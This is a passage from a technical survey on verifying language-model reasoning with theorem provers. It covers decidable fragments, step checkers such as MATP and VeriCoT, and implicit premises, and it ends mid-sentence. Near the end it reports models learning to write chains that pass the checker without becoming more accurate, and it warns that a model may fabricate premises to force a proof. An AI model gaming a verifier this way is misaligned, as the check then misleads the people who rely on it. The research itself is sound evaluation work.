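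At the end of the experiment, 1,062 implications were still undecided, and all of them were invalid. So a timeout can be good statistical evidence of invalidity when a strong prover has had plenty of time and has a record on very similar problems. Such a record exists for few of the arguments that language models write. Suo and Emami tried scoring translations under a rule that counts a timeout as "not entailed". This made no difference, but only because none of their queries timed out.

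### What provers give up for speed

Refutational completeness applies to unlimited searches, but every practical run has a time limit and a memory limit. Many provers also routinely break the conditions for completeness by discarding clauses that are not redundant, in order to find more proofs in the time they have. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes how Prover9 discards any new clause above a maximum weight, and most new clauses once its waiting list is full. Vampire's default algorithm, the limited resource strategy, estimates which waiting clauses it will not reach before its time runs out and discards them.

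Given hundreds or thousands of premises, a prover may first select those that seem relevant to the conclusion. Any proof it finds is still valid for the original argument, since whatever follows from some of the premises follows from all of them. But a countermodel for the selected premises may make one of the omitted premises false, so it does not by itself show that the original argument is invalid.

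Some strategies also leave out inferences that the completeness proof needs, and this often helps. *Selecting the Selection* compared 23 ways of choosing literals in Vampire, with ten seconds per problem, and two incomplete ones were among the most successful. A complete strategy has to allow for proofs that would take years to find, and a ten-second search may do better with fewer possibilities to explore.

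None of these shortcuts affects soundness, so any proof found is still valid, but a failed search no longer shows that no proof exists. According to *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024), Vampire automatically detects when one of its roughly one hundred options makes it incomplete, so it does not report such a failure as a disproof.

### When a failed search is a disproof

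Saturation shows that an argument is invalid only if the prover used all the premises and a complete strategy, and deleted only redundant clauses. It doesn't produce a counterexample that a person could inspect. In Janota's experiment, saturation disproved 814 implications, some of which may have no finite countermodel.

Finite model finding, the other route, does give a counterexample. For a world with two objects, the program creates a true-or-false variable for every possible basic fact, such as "object 1 is a paper" or "the author of object 1 is object 2". It then adds constraints requiring each function to have exactly one value for each object, and each clause to hold whichever objects its variables stand for. A propositional solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that there are none, in which case the program tries three objects. A clause with *k* variables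 has *n*ᵏ instances in a world of *n* objects, so the work grows quickly.

A finite countermodel is easy to check, whoever proposes it. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) gives one for the argument from ∀x(F(x) → G(x)) and G(a) to F(a). An English argument of this form is "every paper is a document, and this is a document, so it is a paper". The countermodel has two objects, 0 and 1. G is true of both, F is true only of 0, and *a* names 1, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

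Language models can propose countermodels too. When Rabern and colleagues asked for them, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 98.7% of the time and the older GPT-4o 10.0%. Most of the failed attempts were well-formed structures that did not refute the argument, typically because they made a premise false. A checker can detect this immediately, so there is little downside to asking a model for a countermodel while the prover looks for a proof.

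### Fragments where every question has an answer

Failing to find a countermodel with up to ten objects proves nothing in general, because the smallest one may have eleven objects or infinitely many. But for some restricted kinds of formula, logicians have shown that if a countermodel exists, one exists below a size that can be calculated in advance. A program can then try every size up to the limit and stop with a definite answer. The best-known fragments of this kind are:

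| Fragment | Restriction | Example | Size of countermodel needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays–Schönfinkel | No function symbols. With the quantifiers moved to the front, every ∃ comes before every ∀. | Some reviewer has read every paper. | At most the number of constants plus the number of ∃s (or one object, if there are none) |
| Monadic | Only properties of single objects, with no relations, functions or equality | Every visitor is a guest. | At most 2ᵏ for *k* properties |
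| Two-variable | No function symbols, and only two variable names, which a formula may reuse | Every paper has a reviewer. | At most exponential in the length of the formulas |
| Guarded | No function symbols. Each quantifier comes with a relation or property that covers all the variables in use. | Anyone who lends someone a book trusts that person. | Finite, but possibly very large |

The restrictions apply to the premises together with the negated conclusion. "Every paper has a reviewer" fits the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment as a conclusion, because its negation, "some paper has no reviewer", is in the fragment. It doesn't fit as a premise, because premises aren't negated. An ordinary prover may run forever on a decidable problem if its strategy doesn't suit the fragment, and even the right procedure takes exponential time or longer in the worst cases.

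Several standard reasoning benchmarks fall inside these fragments. PrOntoQA's sentences, such as "every cat is a mammal", are monadic. ProofWriter and the similar RuleTaker contain facts about named things and rules with a single variable. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid", which fits both the Bernays–Schönfinkel and the two-variable fragment. Rabern and colleagues generated LogicSkills inside the two-variable fragment without equality because that fragment is decidable. A timeout on a puzzle in a decidable fragment reflects the checker's settings more than the puzzle itself.

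FOLIO is less restricted. Its sentence "Holding companies hold several companies" means that for every holding company there exists a company it holds, which puts it outside the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. The sentence is still decidable on its own because it needs only two variables, but decidability may be lost when it is combined with premises that need three.

### Why removing functions is not enough

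A language without function symbols, where only constants name things, is guaranteed to be decidable only if no "there exists" depends on a "for all". Without that restriction, any function can be replaced by a relation. In the argument about Ada, let Author(x, y) mean that y is x's corresponding author, and add the premise ∀x∃y Author(x, y). The first premise becomes ∀x∀y(Paper(x) ∧ Author(x, y) → Member(y)), and author(d) = ada becomes ∀y(Author(d, y) → y = ada).

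Function symbols can be replaced with relations in the same way in any argument, and the new version is valid exactly when the old one is. A program that could decide all arguments without function symbols could therefore decide all of first-order logic, which is impossible. A superposition prover also reintroduces function symbols, since Skolemization turns ∀x∃y Author(x, y) into a statement that contains a new one.

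Such premises can also force a world to be infinite. Suppose that everything has something earlier than it, that "earlier" is transitive, and that nothing is earlier than itself. These premises are consistent, since they hold of the negative whole numbers. In a finite world, though, repeatedly going back to something earlier would eventually lead to an object already visited, which by transitivity would be earlier than itself. A finite model finder would try one size after another and never find a model.

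The logic that Clark and Katz use has no functions or equality, but it can express sentences like "every student saw a teacher", so it is not decidable in general. Their system uses Z3 to compare formulas. It counts a countermodel against a translation but abstains when Z3 times out.

### What first-order premises cannot pin down

If an infinite set of premises is contradictory, completeness guarantees a proof of the contradiction. That proof uses only finitely many of the premises, so some finite part of the set is also contradictory. This property, called compactness, limits what first-order logic can express.

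No set of first-order formulas can express exactly that a lab has finitely many members. If one did, we could add to it the statements "the lab has at least one member", "at least two", "at least three" and so on without end. A proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and any finite number of them is compatible with a finite lab, so no contradiction can be proved. By completeness, the whole set then has a model, and in that model the lab has infinitely many members, which the original formulas were supposed to exclude.

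The same argument applies to reachability, such as whether draft 7 descends from draft 1 through some chain of revisions. When the text gives the chain, a prover can show that draft 7 descends from draft 1 using two premises: a direct revision of a draft descends from it, and descent is transitive. But these premises can never show that one draft does not descend from another, because an interpretation can satisfy them and still make "descends from" true of extra pairs. A full list of the drafts and their revisions can rule out the extra pairs in a particular case, but no set of first-order formulas can do so for chains of every length. The same problem arises in arguments about who could have passed on a message or which software depends on which.

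Any first-order axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also have models with extra "numbers" larger than all of these. An argument can therefore be correct about the ordinary numbers but invalid in first-order logic, because it fails in one of these unintended models.

Gödel's completeness theorem is compatible with the incompleteness theorem he proved in 1931. Completeness guarantees a proof of every sentence that a set of first-order axioms entails. The incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent axioms for arithmetic that a program can list, and that are strong enough to describe basic computation, leave some sentence neither provable nor refutable. Gödel's example of such a sentence is true of the natural numbers but false in some other model of the axioms. The axioms therefore don't entail it, so completeness doesn't guarantee a proof of it.

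Provers can prove much more about numbers and lists by using induction. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) shows Vampire adding suitable instances of induction during its search to prove that the sums of two lists, added together, equal the sum of the joined list. But by Gödel's theorem, no such method can prove every truth about whole numbers.

### Claims that do not fit

Language models also reason with words such as "might", "probably", "normally" and "because". A translator can always produce some formula for a sentence containing these words, but the formula often leaves out part of the meaning.

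If a translator renders "Ada must be a member" as a single predicate, MustBeMember(ada), a prover can't derive from it that Ada is a member. A more careful translation treats possible situations as objects and reads "must" as "in every relevant situation". This works for many kinds of reasoning about possibility and necessity, but the translator has to decide which situations are relevant, and that decision affects which conclusions follow.

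First-order logic has no formula for "most", so it can't exactly express "Most corresponding authors are members", which is stronger than "some are" and weaker than "all are". A translator who writes "all" instead turns a likely premise into a certain one. If an argument needs ten independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%, but the prover gives the same result as if they were all certain.

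The default "Corresponding authors are normally members" allows exceptions. A reader may conclude that a particular corresponding author is a member, then drop that conclusion on learning that the author is a visitor. First-order logic cannot withdraw a conclusion this way, because adding premises never removes a consequence. If the translator writes "all" and the text mentions a visiting corresponding author who is not a member, the premises contradict each other and everything follows. Some benchmarks add their own default. The closed-world version of ProofWriter counts any statement that the premises do not establish as false by convention, even though the premises may not entail its negation.

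A first-order translation can lose a causal claim. For example, "If draft 7 had been rejected, Ada would have left" becomes Rejected(d) → Left(ada). That formula is true simply because draft 7 was not rejected, and Rejected(d) → ¬Left(ada) is true for the same reason, so the translation doesn't capture what would have happened. To recover that claim, the premises would have to describe how the events depend on each other and what changes when someone intervenes.

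A checker can decline such sentences. Clark and Katz's system does not support modality, quantifiers like "most" or full temporal meaning, and it declines sentences it can't interpret instead of guessing. It can therefore check fewer arguments, but that is better than proving a different claim from the one in the text.

### Checking that the premises are consistent

A checker can test whether premises contradict each other by running the prover on them alone. If they do, a fair search will eventually find a contradiction. If they are consistent, the checker needs a model or a saturated set to confirm it, but there may be no finite model and the search may never end. No method can avoid this problem in every case, because premises are consistent exactly when they do not entail a contradiction, and no program can recognise every failure of entailment.

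Checking the premises for consistency is still worthwhile in practice. Short puzzles usually have small models, which a model finder discovers quickly. For longer arguments, a checker can also examine the proof. If the proof never uses the negated conclusion, the premises alone are contradictory. A proof that does use it doesn't show that the premises are consistent. Trying to prove the conclusion's negation also helps, because the premises are inconsistent if both the conclusion and its negation can be proved. If none of these methods gives an answer, the checker should report the proof and state that it could not confirm consistency.

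### What each verdict allows a reader to believe

The entries below assume that the prover has no bugs, and they apply to the original English only if the translation is faithful.

| Outcome | What a reader may believe | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the conclusion, and a model of the premises | The conclusion is true if the premises are, and the premises are consistent. | Whether the premises are true |
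| Proof of the conclusion, but the consistency check did not finish | The conclusion follows from the premises. | Whether the premises are contradictory, so that anything would follow |
| Contradiction found in the premises | At least one premise is false as translated. | Whether the argument works once someone corrects the premises |
| Proof of the negation, and a model of the premises | The conclusion is false if the premises are true. | Whether the premises are true |
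| Finite countermodel that satisfies all the premises | The conclusion does not follow, and anyone can check why. | Whether the conclusion is true anyway, or follows with another premise |
| Saturation with a complete strategy and all the premises | The conclusion does not follow, although there may be no example to inspect. | Whether the conclusion is true anyway, or follows with another premise |
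| Countermodels for both the conclusion and its negation | The premises leave the question open. | Whether the conclusion is true |
| Saturation with an incomplete strategy or only some of the premises | Nothing about validity | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Timeout | Nothing certain. It is weak evidence of invalidity if the prover has a good record on similar problems with the same time limit. | Whether the conclusion follows |

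## How is a chain of model reasoning checked step by step?

A prover can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises even if the model's reasons for it are bad. To check those reasons, a system must also translate each step and test it. This is easiest when the text states every premise the argument needs, as logic puzzles are supposed to. Some systems also supply premises that the text leaves out, which raises further problems.

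### Good steps and good chains

Suppose the premises about Ada also include "Bo is not a member". A model that is asked whether Ada is a member might answer "True" after writing either of these chains:

| Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|
| 1. Draft 7's corresponding author is a member. | 1. Draft 7 is a paper. |
| 2. Bo is a member. | 2. Draft 7's corresponding author is Ada. |
| 3. Draft 7's corresponding author is Ada. | 3. Bo is not a member. |
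| 4. Ada is a member. | |

Chain A contains a false step, which contradicts the premise that Bo is not a member. The mistake is harmless because no other step depends on it. Every step in chain B is true, but it omits the rule that corresponding authors are members, and nothing follows about Ada without that rule. A checker that only counted false steps would rank chain B above chain A.

Researchers who build step checkers often assume that each step can be judged locally, from the problem and the steps before it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) measured what local checks miss by having people judge 2,598 answers that three open models gave to questions requiring several facts. In 145 answers, the evidence supported every step, but the chain didn't address the question or didn't establish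 the answer. For example, one model was asked whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was, but answered "Please Give".

In another 371 answers, some step had no support, although the final answer followed from the steps as written. Some of these unsupported steps were harmful. Of all the answers that followed from their written steps, 199 were wrong, which can happen when an answer rests on an unsupported step. Chu and colleagues also tried three existing tools that compare a model's claims with the evidence. When set to flag at most 5% of the good answers, the best tool caught only 11% of the 145 answers, because those answers contain no unsupported step to find.

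### How MATP works

MATP, short for Multi-step Automatic Theorem Proving, uses Vampire to test both the steps and the chain. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, designed it for problems whose conclusion the premises either prove or refute. It takes the premises, the conclusion, the model's steps, the model's answer and the correct answer, and proceeds as follows:

1. A script splits the reasoning into sentences and drops uncertain ones, which it recognises by expressions such as "possible" or "not necessarily".
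2. GPT-4o translates the premises, steps and conclusion in a single pass, which makes it more likely that the same phrase gets the same predicate throughout. A second script rewrites the formulas in TPTP notation.
3. Vampire tries to prove the conclusion and its negation from the premises. If the result contradicts the correct answer, or the formulas don't run, GPT-4o translates everything again. MATP gives up after three attempts.
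4. Vampire tests each step against the premises in the same way, and MATP labels the step "True", "False" or "Unknown".
5. MATP goes through the true steps in order and collects a *proof path*. It adds a step only if the steps already in the path don't entail it.
6. Vampire tests whether the path, without the premises, gives the correct verdict on the conclusion.

For chain A, the path consists of steps 1 and 3. MATP leaves out step 2 because it is false, and step 4 because steps 1 and 3 already entail it. This path proves that Ada is a member. For chain B, the path includes all three steps, but together they don't prove the conclusion.

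MATP then sorts the chain into one of six classes:

| Class | Model's answer | Steps | Valid proof path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Right | All true | Yes |
| T2 (chain A) | Right | Some false or unknown | Yes |
| T3 (chain B) | Right | All true | No |
| T4 | Right | Some false or unknown | No |
| F1 | Wrong | All true | Not considered |
| F2 | Wrong | Some false or unknown | Not considered |

A chain can pass the path test just by stating the conclusion, provided it follows from the premises. The step that states it enters the path, and the path then proves the conclusion trivially. Chain B would move up to T1 if "Ada is a member" were added at the end, even though it never mentions the rule. A chain consisting of only that sentence would also reach T1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that T1 chains can skip steps. Excluding the conclusion from the path would fail both of these chains and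 still pass chain A.

The test can also be too strict, because the path doesn't include the premises. If a model wrote only "Draft 7's corresponding author is a member" and answered "True", its chain would fail for not repeating that the author is Ada.

### What MATP found

Zheng and colleagues took 1,083 problems from three collections, including PrOntoQA-OOD, a variant of PrOntoQA, and had ten models solve each one, which gave 10,830 chains. To measure how well MATP labels individual steps, three authors labelled the steps of 600 chains by hand, using only problems whose translations ran. For comparison, the team prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge the steps directly.

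| | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 384 | 344 | 355 |
| Step labels, MATP (macro F1) | 94.3% | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| Step labels, GPT-4o as judge | 47.8% | 49.4% | 45.2% |
| Step labels, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3% | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Premise sentences equivalent to a reference translation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.3% |
| Verdicts that match the correct answer, where the formulas ran | 99.9% | 99.2% | 70.9% |
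| Chains that MATP failed to analyse | 1.0% | 1.2% | 31.9% |

Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and the judges' low scores don't mean that they got half the steps wrong. If a judge labels 99 of 100 true steps "True" and the other "Unknown", it scores 99.5% on "True" and zero on "Unknown", for an average of about 50%. This probably also explains why MATP scored only 55.4% on the PrOntoQA-OOD steps of LLaMA 3.1 70B but 100% on those of eight of the other nine models. Each of those figures comes from only 20 chains.

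A second test compares MATP with language models more fairly. Zheng and colleagues corrupted correct PrOntoQA-OOD proofs to produce 200 chains, 50 in each class from T1 to T4. MATP classified 99% of them correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o. MATP took about 9 seconds per problem, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 96.

The classes also show differences between models with similar accuracy. On PrOntoQA-OOD, general models and models trained to reason were about equally accurate, but more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's chains were in T1, while LLaMA 3.1 8B often had no valid proof path. On one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 was asked whether Fiona is not big. It proved instead that Anne is big, and its answer about Fiona happened to be right.

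### Checking without the correct answer

MATP uses the correct answer to decide when to translate again, but someone checking a new argument doesn't have that answer. On FOLIO, about 96.1% of the translations ran, and 70.9% of those gave the right verdict, which comes to 68.1% of all chains. MATP analysed the same share after up to three attempts, so the 70.9% already includes the benefit of retrying, and a single attempt would presumably do worse. Without the correct answer, MATP also couldn't filter out the wrong verdicts, and would report them along with the right ones instead of setting nearly a third of the chains aside.

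Comparing the verdict with the correct answer doesn't catch mistranslated steps. On one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which doesn't follow from the premises, so MATP labelled a good step "Unknown" and moved the chain from T1 to T2.

Most of the failures on FOLIO came from translation. GPT-4o left out details. For example, its translation of a sentence about a song by BtoB 4u omitted that BtoB 4u is a boy band. It translated an exclusive "either ... or" as an ordinary "or", and wrote comparisons in a form that isn't valid first-order logic. It also used two different predicates for "referee observer" in one problem, which breaks the link between two sentences even if each translation is fine on its own.

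This helps explain why 88.3% of the sentences were right but only 70.9% of the verdicts. A verdict also usually depends on several sentences. If it depends on three, and errors are independent, the chance all three are right is about 69%. Some of the mismatches came from FOLIO itself, as Zheng and colleagues list seven problems that appear to have labelling errors. In such cases MATP may reject a correct translation because it disagrees with a wrong answer. Showing GPT-4o its previous failed translation didn't reduce the number of failures.

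MATP labels a step "Unknown" both when the premises neither prove nor refute it and when Vampire runs out of time, and earlier systems used "Uncertain" the same way. Zheng and colleagues assume the first case for every such step, which is probably right for short puzzles but not safe for harder arguments. In LogicTrack, Hu and colleagues give undecided steps partial credit because the solver may have reached its limit, but a reader can't tell from a single score whether it did.

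### Finding and repairing the faulty formula

MATP can't identify which formula is wrong, so it translates the whole problem again. An older system, described in *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024), could identify the wrong formula because it had a correct translation to compare with. McGinness and Baumgartner had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro translate PrOntoQA puzzles, which they call steamroller problems, into if-then rules. They also wrote a grammar by hand that translates the puzzles' limited English without errors.

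The program SEDAC checked the model's formulas one at a time. It used the first-order prover Beagle to test whether the correct formulas, which came from the grammar, entailed the model's formula. If they didn't, SEDAC tried standard repairs, such as reversing the arrow or negating the second half of the rule, and kept only those that the correct formulas entailed. If several repairs survived, it chose the one that allowed the model's translation to prove the most sentences of the original.

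In a worked example of SEDAC, the premises are that integers are not fruity and that Wren is an integer. The model translated the first premise as ∀x(Fruity(x) → Integer(x)), "everything fruity is an integer", so it couldn't be used to prove that Wren is not fruity. SEDAC negated the second half to get ∀x(Fruity(x) → ¬Integer(x)), which is equivalent to the original sentence, and the proof then succeeded.

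With all repairs, accuracy rose from 76% to 98% for GPT-3.5, from 67% to 96% for Gemini Pro, and from 94% to 99.5% for GPT-4. But the full set of repairs relies on a perfect grammar. Anyone who has one doesn't need the model's translation, and McGinness and Baumgartner note that most real uses would have no such reference. Without the grammar, SEDAC could fix only superficial problems, such as "cat" and "cats" becoming different predicates, and accuracy reached 87% for GPT-3.5 and 77% for Gemini Pro.

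SEDAC's test also catches only formulas that go beyond what the original supports, not formulas that leave out part of its meaning. The mistranslation "some paper's corresponding author is a member" follows from the correct premises about Ada, so it would pass, even though it makes the proof impossible.

### What should a step be tested against?

MATP tests each step against the premises alone. Other systems add the earlier steps, or use only the statements that the step cites. The choice can change the result, as these three steps show:

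| Step | Premises alone | Premises and all earlier steps | Cited statements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft 8 is a paper", with no reason given | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "So draft 8's corresponding author is a member", citing the rule and the step above | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Ada is a member", citing only that draft 7 is a paper and that its corresponding author is Ada | Passes | Passes | Fails |

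If the premises entail every earlier step, adding those steps to the premises doesn't change which conclusions follow, though it may shorten the prover's search. The first two tests can therefore disagree only after a step that the premises don't entail. If a chain has one early error, MATP may fail a series of later steps even though they follow from the steps before them. A system that adds earlier steps to the premises can show where the error occurred, but it may also pass conclusions that rest on it.

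If the mistaken step contradicts the premises, as "Bo is a member" does in chain A, every later step passes. *SymDiag* (2026) therefore tests each step for consistency as well as entailment, and LogicTrack adds a conclusion to its context only after the step's score clears a threshold. Testing whether each step follows from the premises alone and whether it follows from the earlier steps would give the clearest report, because a step that passes only the second test depends on an earlier mistake.

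Testing a step against only the statements it cites checks the reason the model gave. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Prover9 to test each step this way and then to test whether the goal follows from the premises that the solution used. In one solution, the model QwQ-32B concluded from two facts that a hazard was under control but didn't cite the rule connecting them, so Prover9 rejected the step. MATP would accept it because the rule is among the problem's premises. A lawyer who needs to see the whole argument would want the stricter test, but the rejection would be a false alarm for someone who only wants to know whether the claim is right.

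Getting more steps to pass a check doesn't necessarily produce better answers. LogicTrack checks each step against the statements it cites and any background assumptions it states. On FOLIO, LogicTrack's retries cut the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that failed this check from about three quarters to 27.8%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%.

Smaller steps make errors easier to locate and each check easier for the prover. *SymStep* (2026) uses the smallest steps, checking one claim at a time. But each extra step adds a sentence to translate. If each translation independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a chain of 20 steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad translation.

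### Small slips and temporary assumptions

A proof checker that requires each step to apply a named rule exactly is stricter than a prover, which only checks whether the step follows. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models prove 400 propositional theorems in a small formal language called NDL, and ran two versions of its proof checker. One enforced every rule, and the other allowed slips such as reversing the two halves of an "and". The tolerant version's acceptance rate was 19 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 30 points for GPT-5 (62% with the strict version and 92% with the tolerant one), but only 6 for Claude Opus 4.5 (93% and 99%).

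Many of the slips involved logically equivalent formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned one proof correctly but failed because it parsed "A and B and C" as grouped to the left, while NDL groups to the right. A prover that tests entailment would accept either grouping. It would also accept a step that skips ten intermediate ones, so if the purpose is to check that the model has explained its reasoning, the check needs to limit how much a single step can skip.

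Temporary assumptions are harder to handle. A proof by contradiction might begin "Suppose Ada is not a member" and end by withdrawing that assumption. MATP's method doesn't account for this. The supposition is false when tested against the premises alone, and the steps that depend on it may be too. The filter also drops sentences containing the word "contradict", which may be the ones that complete the proof. NDL avoids the problem by marking where each assumption begins and ends. A checker for ordinary English would have to work out these boundaries from the text and add each assumption to the premises only for the steps between them.

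### Comparison with newer judges

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old models by now, so MATP's advantage over them says little about current ones. Wu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They measured how often different checkers agreed with human experts about steps and whole proofs:

| Checker | Steps | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, without extended reasoning | 77.3% | 71.5% |
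| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, with extended reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The judges, unlike the systems with Prover9, had reference solutions to compare with. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did much better as a translator for a prover than as a judge.

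One judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, rejected a valid step that combined three statements. The judges also accepted QwQ-32B's step with the missing rule, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. Accepting that step is an error only under a strict standard, which Prover9 and the human experts, four of the paper's own authors, both applied.

The problems also favoured the prover, because Wu and colleagues generated them from formulas and gave the translator examples pairing formulas with their English versions. Real prose would be harder to translate, as FOLIO was for MATP. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

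Models may judge a step more accurately when they see it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models, including the strongest they tested, often write an invalid inference in the middle of a proof and then reject the same inference when it is shown alone. A checker could therefore send the steps it can translate reliably to the prover and ask a model about each remaining step in isolation.

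## What happens when an argument leaves premises unstated?

Everyday arguments leave many of their premises unstated. In *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025) give the example "Curtis has only visited Ecuador, so he didn't visit Belize." Any reader would accept this, but two constants in first-order logic can name the same object, so the argument is invalid until someone adds the premise that Belize and Ecuador are different places.

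A checker that allows only stated premises, as MATP does, rejects much ordinary reasoning. Without its method for supplying premises, *VeriCoT* passed only 2.9% of a model's chains of thought on biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax-law questions, although about 80% of the answers were right.

A language model can write the missing premises, but its choice of premises can then decide the verdict. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) told DeepSeek v3.2 whether a claim followed from a premise or contradicted it, and had it write the steps in between. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the same model wrote helpful premises, which lead to the claim, and unhelpful ones, which leave it open or contradict it. Both studies deliberately had the model write premises to fit a specified result. In a checker,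 that ability is a risk because a model under pressure to produce a proof may fabricate premises for it.

### Two ways to fill the same gap

Suppose a model writes: "Every paper's corresponding author is a member of the lab. Ada is draft 7's corresponding author, so she is a member." This argument omits the premise that draft 7 is a paper. Either of these additions makes it valid:

| Supplied premise | Formula |
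|---|---|
| Draft 7 is a paper. | Paper(d) |
| If Ada is draft 7's corresponding author, she is a member. | author(d) = ada → Member(ada) |

"Draft 7 is a paper" is a fair reading, because the writer applied a rule about papers to draft 7. A reviewer can also check it without knowing who belongs to the lab. Adding the conditional about Ada amounts to assuming the conclusion. The text already states that she is the corresponding author, so anyone who accepts the conditional has accepted that she is a member. The conditional would complete the argument even if the lab had no rule about papers.

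A prover accepts both additions, since each is consistent with the text and gives a valid proof. Preferring the premise that assumes least would make things worse, because it would favor the conditional "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". Any premise that completes an argument must entail this conditional, so it is the weakest premise that works. Given the lab's rule, Paper(d) entails the conditional about Ada, but not vice versa. Paper(d), the fair premise, therefore assumes more, but it is preferable because someone can find out whether it is true.

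A disguised conclusion can also look like a general rule. The prompt Noble and colleagues gave their model included a worked example that moves from "A stricken butterfly has wings" to "A stricken butterfly wavers on wings". The example's background knowledge was ∀x∀y(Has(x, y) → WaversOn(x, y)), meaning that anything that has something wavers on it. This rule is too broad, since it also implies that a dog that has a bone wavers on the bone.

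### How VeriCoT supplies premises

VeriCoT uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate and the SMT solver Z3 to test. It takes the steps of a chain in order:

1. Claude translates the step into a formula, adding new predicates if the existing ones are not enough. If this keeps failing, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests the formula against the premises and steps accepted so far. If they contradict it, VeriCoT marks the step "contradiction". If they entail it, the step passes.
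3. If they do neither, Claude proposes premises from the question, an accompanying document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict what it has already accepted.
4. Z3 tests the step again with the new premises. If it still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks it "ungrounded".

A language model can then judge the supplied premises by checking whether the document supports those attributed to it and whether the commonsense ones are acceptable.

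In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a reasoning step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. Claude supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the step follows. If the step were the false claim that Charlie is at most 15, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction, contrary to the paper, because the premise only limits his age to 18, which is compatible with 15. VeriCoT would move on to step 3 and ask Claude for premises that support the false claim.

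Supplying unstated premises can also expose mistakes. One reasoning chain started from the premise that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and ended with the conclusion that these channels could deliver large polymer drugs. Claude supplied the premise that such drugs weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction.

The researchers tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter, biomedical questions with research abstracts (BioASQ), and tax law questions (SARA). The last row of this table follows from the three rows above it.

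| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that passed without supplied premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that passed with supplied premises | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, chains that passed (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, chains that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

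On ProofWriter, whose puzzles state their own rules, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. It is much weaker evidence on BioASQ and SARA, where arguments depend on outside knowledge. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so chance could explain why their answers were right slightly more often. A failure on either set is hardly evidence that the answer is wrong.

Depending on the set, the judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to a document and 84% to 93% of the commonsense ones. The lowest figure was for commonsense premises about tax law. The judge is a language model, so it may accept a plausible falsehood.

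### What happens when models learn from the verdicts

VeriCoT's feedback helps more reasoning chains pass its checks but has little effect on accuracy. When Claude revised its reasoning in response to the errors, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On SARA, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.4%.

Some revisions remove the part the checker can't handle. One tax-law chain failed because one step was that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT can't express possibility. Claude deleted the step and the chain passed. The paper describes the step as unnecessary, but a lawyer might have wanted the caveat.

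Training on the verdicts had a similar effect. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Claude's chains. On ProofWriter, its accuracy was 51.1% when they trained it only on chains that had passed and 47.3% when they chose chains at random. On BioASQ the difference was about one point. They then trained the model to prefer chains that pass over chains that fail. This raised the pass rate from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ and from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter, but accuracy changed by less than one point on either set. The verdicts were therefore useful for choosing training examples, but the preference training mainly taught the model to write chains that pass.

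### Does added knowledge make verdicts more accurate?

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) uses a language model to translate a whole argument into a program for Z3. The program separates the stated claims from "common knowledge", which contains any unstated assumptions the model treats as necessary. FoVer reports an error if this knowledge contradicts the claims or includes the conclusion itself. In the paper's experiments, the check for the conclusion never found it there. But the check looks only for the conclusion as written, so it would miss the conditional about Ada.

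Two of the test sets come from REVEAL, which contains reasoning that language models wrote and people's labels for whether it is logically correct. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

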